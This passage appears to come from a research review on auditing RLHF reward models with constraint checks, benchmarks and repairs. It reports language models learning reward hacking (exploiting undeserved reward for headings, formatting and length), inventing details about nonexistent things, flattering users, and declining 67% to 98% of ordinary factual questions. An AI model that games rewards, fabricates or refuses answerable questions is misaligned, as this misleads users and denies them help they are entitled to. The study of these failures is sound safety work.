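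Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this formula in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They edited copies of a reward model to value headings, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did. They fixed their forecasts, then used these copies to train six language models further, in 54 runs of 200 steps. One forecast used the average drop in score when a program deletes the feature, which is what a constraint check would measure. The other used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward.

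For the six copies in the main analysis, the deletion test and the covariance both correctly forecast the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was the same across the starting models. The deletion test explained 50% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length, and the covariance explained 82%. Length accounted for nearly all of the difference. A program can't delete length the way it deletes a heading, but longer responses tend to have more headings, so they gained when headings were given a higher value. A violation measured by deletion is therefore a good guide to the direction of the changes training will cause, but a poor guide to their size.

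Testing one feature at a time can also understate the problem. In the same experiment, deleting headings and bold type lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations. Deleting list markers lowered it by only 0.028, so an auditor who tested only list markers would have called them harmless. Deleting all three lowered the score by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops.

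Small reward gaps can matter if training continues long enough. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds* used β = 0.005. At the theoretical optimum, a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses multiplies their relative probability by e², or about 7.4. After 200 steps, the runs had covered about a quarter of the distance to that optimum, which implies a factor closer to 1.6. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues from theory that training on a flawed reward may cause a sudden change in the style of behaviour.

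However, a large violation may have little effect if the reward model only fails to penalise a fault. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the small reward models scored responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion about the same as other responses, while the stronger models scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The small models' scores clearly break the constraint that a wrong answer must lose. But training hardly changed how often the language models followed wrong suggestions, because doing so did not increase the reward. Auditors should therefore repair violations in which the worse response scores higher before those in which the two responses tie.

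### Do better test scores produce better language models?

Even a large, genuine violation may not be worth fixing if scores on such tests don't predict how well the final language model performs. Most of the evidence on this link concerns reward models' accuracy on benchmarks, and it is much stronger for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train language models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring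 reward models barely helped because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. The paper calls accuracy a "prerequisite" for good training but says it is not sufficient.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in an earlier, more tightly controlled experiment. The researchers made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

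Tests that match a reward model's intended use tend to better predict the results of training with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while a benchmark about cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation with the performance of trained models than other benchmarks have. For generative reward models, the reasons behind a verdict seem to matter. In *R-Align* (2026), verdict accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with training results on three benchmarks. On one of these, a score that also checked the stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone.

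These studies mostly use benchmarks or other models to judge the trained language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) used human votes. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, nine reward models each picked preferred responses from the same 128,000, and the language models trained on their choices were compared using 12,190 human votes. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the outcome, so these studies do not make accuracy useless.

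Constraint checks can find a particular fault in a reward model, but an auditor shouldn't add up violation rates and treat the total as a measure of quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 16 test designs on mathematics problems predicted how far a reward model's scores would diverge from true accuracy as best-of-n sampling chose among more and more responses. In one design, the reward model had to rank a correct solution above one wrong solution written in three styles. This explained 21% of the variation among 14 reward models. When the three wrong solutions came from different language models, the figure was 92%. A test built from edited copies of one response thus covers too little variety to rank reward models overall.

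Kim and colleagues also warn about perfecting any such test, because the designs that best predicted this growing gap were not the best at predicting PPO results.

More accurate judges can even train worse writers. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of short stories to match the verdicts of a larger judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained with the non-reasoning judge reached the higher peak rating. For one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. However, the larger judge also supplied the ratings, and because it answers without reasoning, it may share biases with the non-reasoning judges. A different judge preferred the stories from those judges' writers in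 only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle which kind of judge trains better writers.

### What happens after a repair

Correlations across reward models can't establish that repairing a violation helps, since the models differ in many other ways. A more basic difficulty, Terragni points out, is that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters, whereas a programmer can trace a failed test in ordinary software to a line of code. A developer can therefore remove the symptom without fixing the cause.

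Direct tests of repairs have shown modest gains. Wu and colleagues penalized differences in the scores a reward model gave to paraphrases, and another language model rated the resulting responses somewhat better. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* reports that its repaired reward model resisted misleading edits better, while the language models trained with it wrote about as well as before, or slightly better. For each of ten reward models, Zang and colleagues compared a language model trained on clean prompts with one trained on altered prompts. This tests a narrower benefit, whether a robust reward model keeps training stable when the prompts are noisy.

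Some repairs look good only at first. In the forecasting experiment, the covariance method ranked the six main edits by how much they would change undeserved reward. Its rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.94 over the first 30 steps but −0.77 by step 200. The language models had moved furthest from their starting point when the edit lowered the value of headings, as a developer would do to repair a bias towards formatting. The late undeserved reward lay outside the five features under study. In a follow-up test, lowering the value of formatting again moved the models further than raising it, but true quality did not fall, so such repairs need not do harm. The reversal did not occur when the reward model was replaced with one trained on more data or on a different base model.

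Training for invariance is risky because a scorer can be consistently wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five consistency training methods to versions of Llama-3.1-8B with known faults. In the base model, the tendency to flatter the user grew by 19.8%, while the tendency to exploit the reward shrank by 16.0%. In the instruction-trained version, flattery hardly changed. The paper tested language models, but a reward model that gives every paraphrase of a false answer the same high score is also consistently wrong.

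To find out whether a repair helps, a developer therefore has to train with both the old and the new reward model for more than a few dozen steps, and measure more than the feature that prompted the repair.

### Failures that no test set contains

During training, the language model's responses drift away from those in any fixed test set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions on the original distribution do not guarantee good predictions on the distribution that training creates.

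Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that raises its reward by five points, and all other responses score the same. A test set of 400 responses has a 4% chance of containing even one example. Best-of-64 sampling would select a response with the phrase on about 0.6% of prompts. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5 would, at its optimum, multiply the phrase's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the phrase would appear in 69% of responses. Finding no violations in 400 cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 0.75% among responses like those in the test.

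In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues found that formatting earned no undeserved reward when they picked the best of up to 256 responses from the untrained models. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, it accounted for 35% of the undeserved reward in one pairing. All eight deletion rules together explained only 6% to 30% of the undeserved reward. Adding length brought the total to half at most, so most of what the language models had learned to exploit was something nobody had listed.

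Questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist revealed part of what a violation does not show. Two of the small reward models had the same accuracy, 79.8%, and had learned from the same preference data. Language models trained with one of them invented details about 97% to 100% of the nonexistent things. Those trained with the other did so for only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

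A constraint check before training could have caught the first fault, since that reward model already scored invented details well above honest uncertainty. The second fault was harder to foresee because the other reward model showed no preference for evasion on responses from the untrained Qwen model. That preference appeared only in what the language model wrote after training. An auditor should therefore build new test cases from the language model's current responses as training goes on.

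Constraints on pairs of responses to one prompt cannot detect some failures. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the stories from a highly rated language model began with the same line. Each story may deserve its score, but the repetition is noticeable only when someone reads many of them together.

### Constraint checks and other methods

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
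|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | how often the scorer disagrees with the labels on typical pairs | the cause, and any bias that the annotators share |
| Constraint check | a named fault and how often it occurs in chosen cases | faults that nobody thought to test |
| Adversarial search | texts that defeat the scorer, including unexpected ones | how common such texts are |
| Interpretability | which parts of the network produce an effect | whether the effect is a fault, and how often it matters |

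If annotators favour confident wrong answers, a reward model that also favours them will be more accurate on held-out annotations. A constraint check avoids this problem when the way the tester made the pair determines which response should score higher. For example, if the tester replaces a true date with a false one, the original should score higher.

A search can find constraints that a tester would not have thought of. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for pairs of responses that the stronger reward models scored almost equally and the small one scored very differently. A language model described the differences in 228 such pairs, and the descriptions fell into 25 groups. Headings, lists of key points, lists of resources, disclaimers and closing summaries appeared mainly in the responses that the small model overrated. These features were only candidates, since a feature can appear in overrated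 responses without being the reason for their scores. The deletion test confirmed that one of the small reward models gave undeserved reward for headings, and it mostly ruled out closing summaries as a cause.

Interpretability methods work best after a constraint check because activation patching needs a consistent change in score to trace, as experiments on the retrieval model TAS-B showed. When a controlled edit reliably reproduces a violation, researchers can compare the network's activations on the original and edited inputs.
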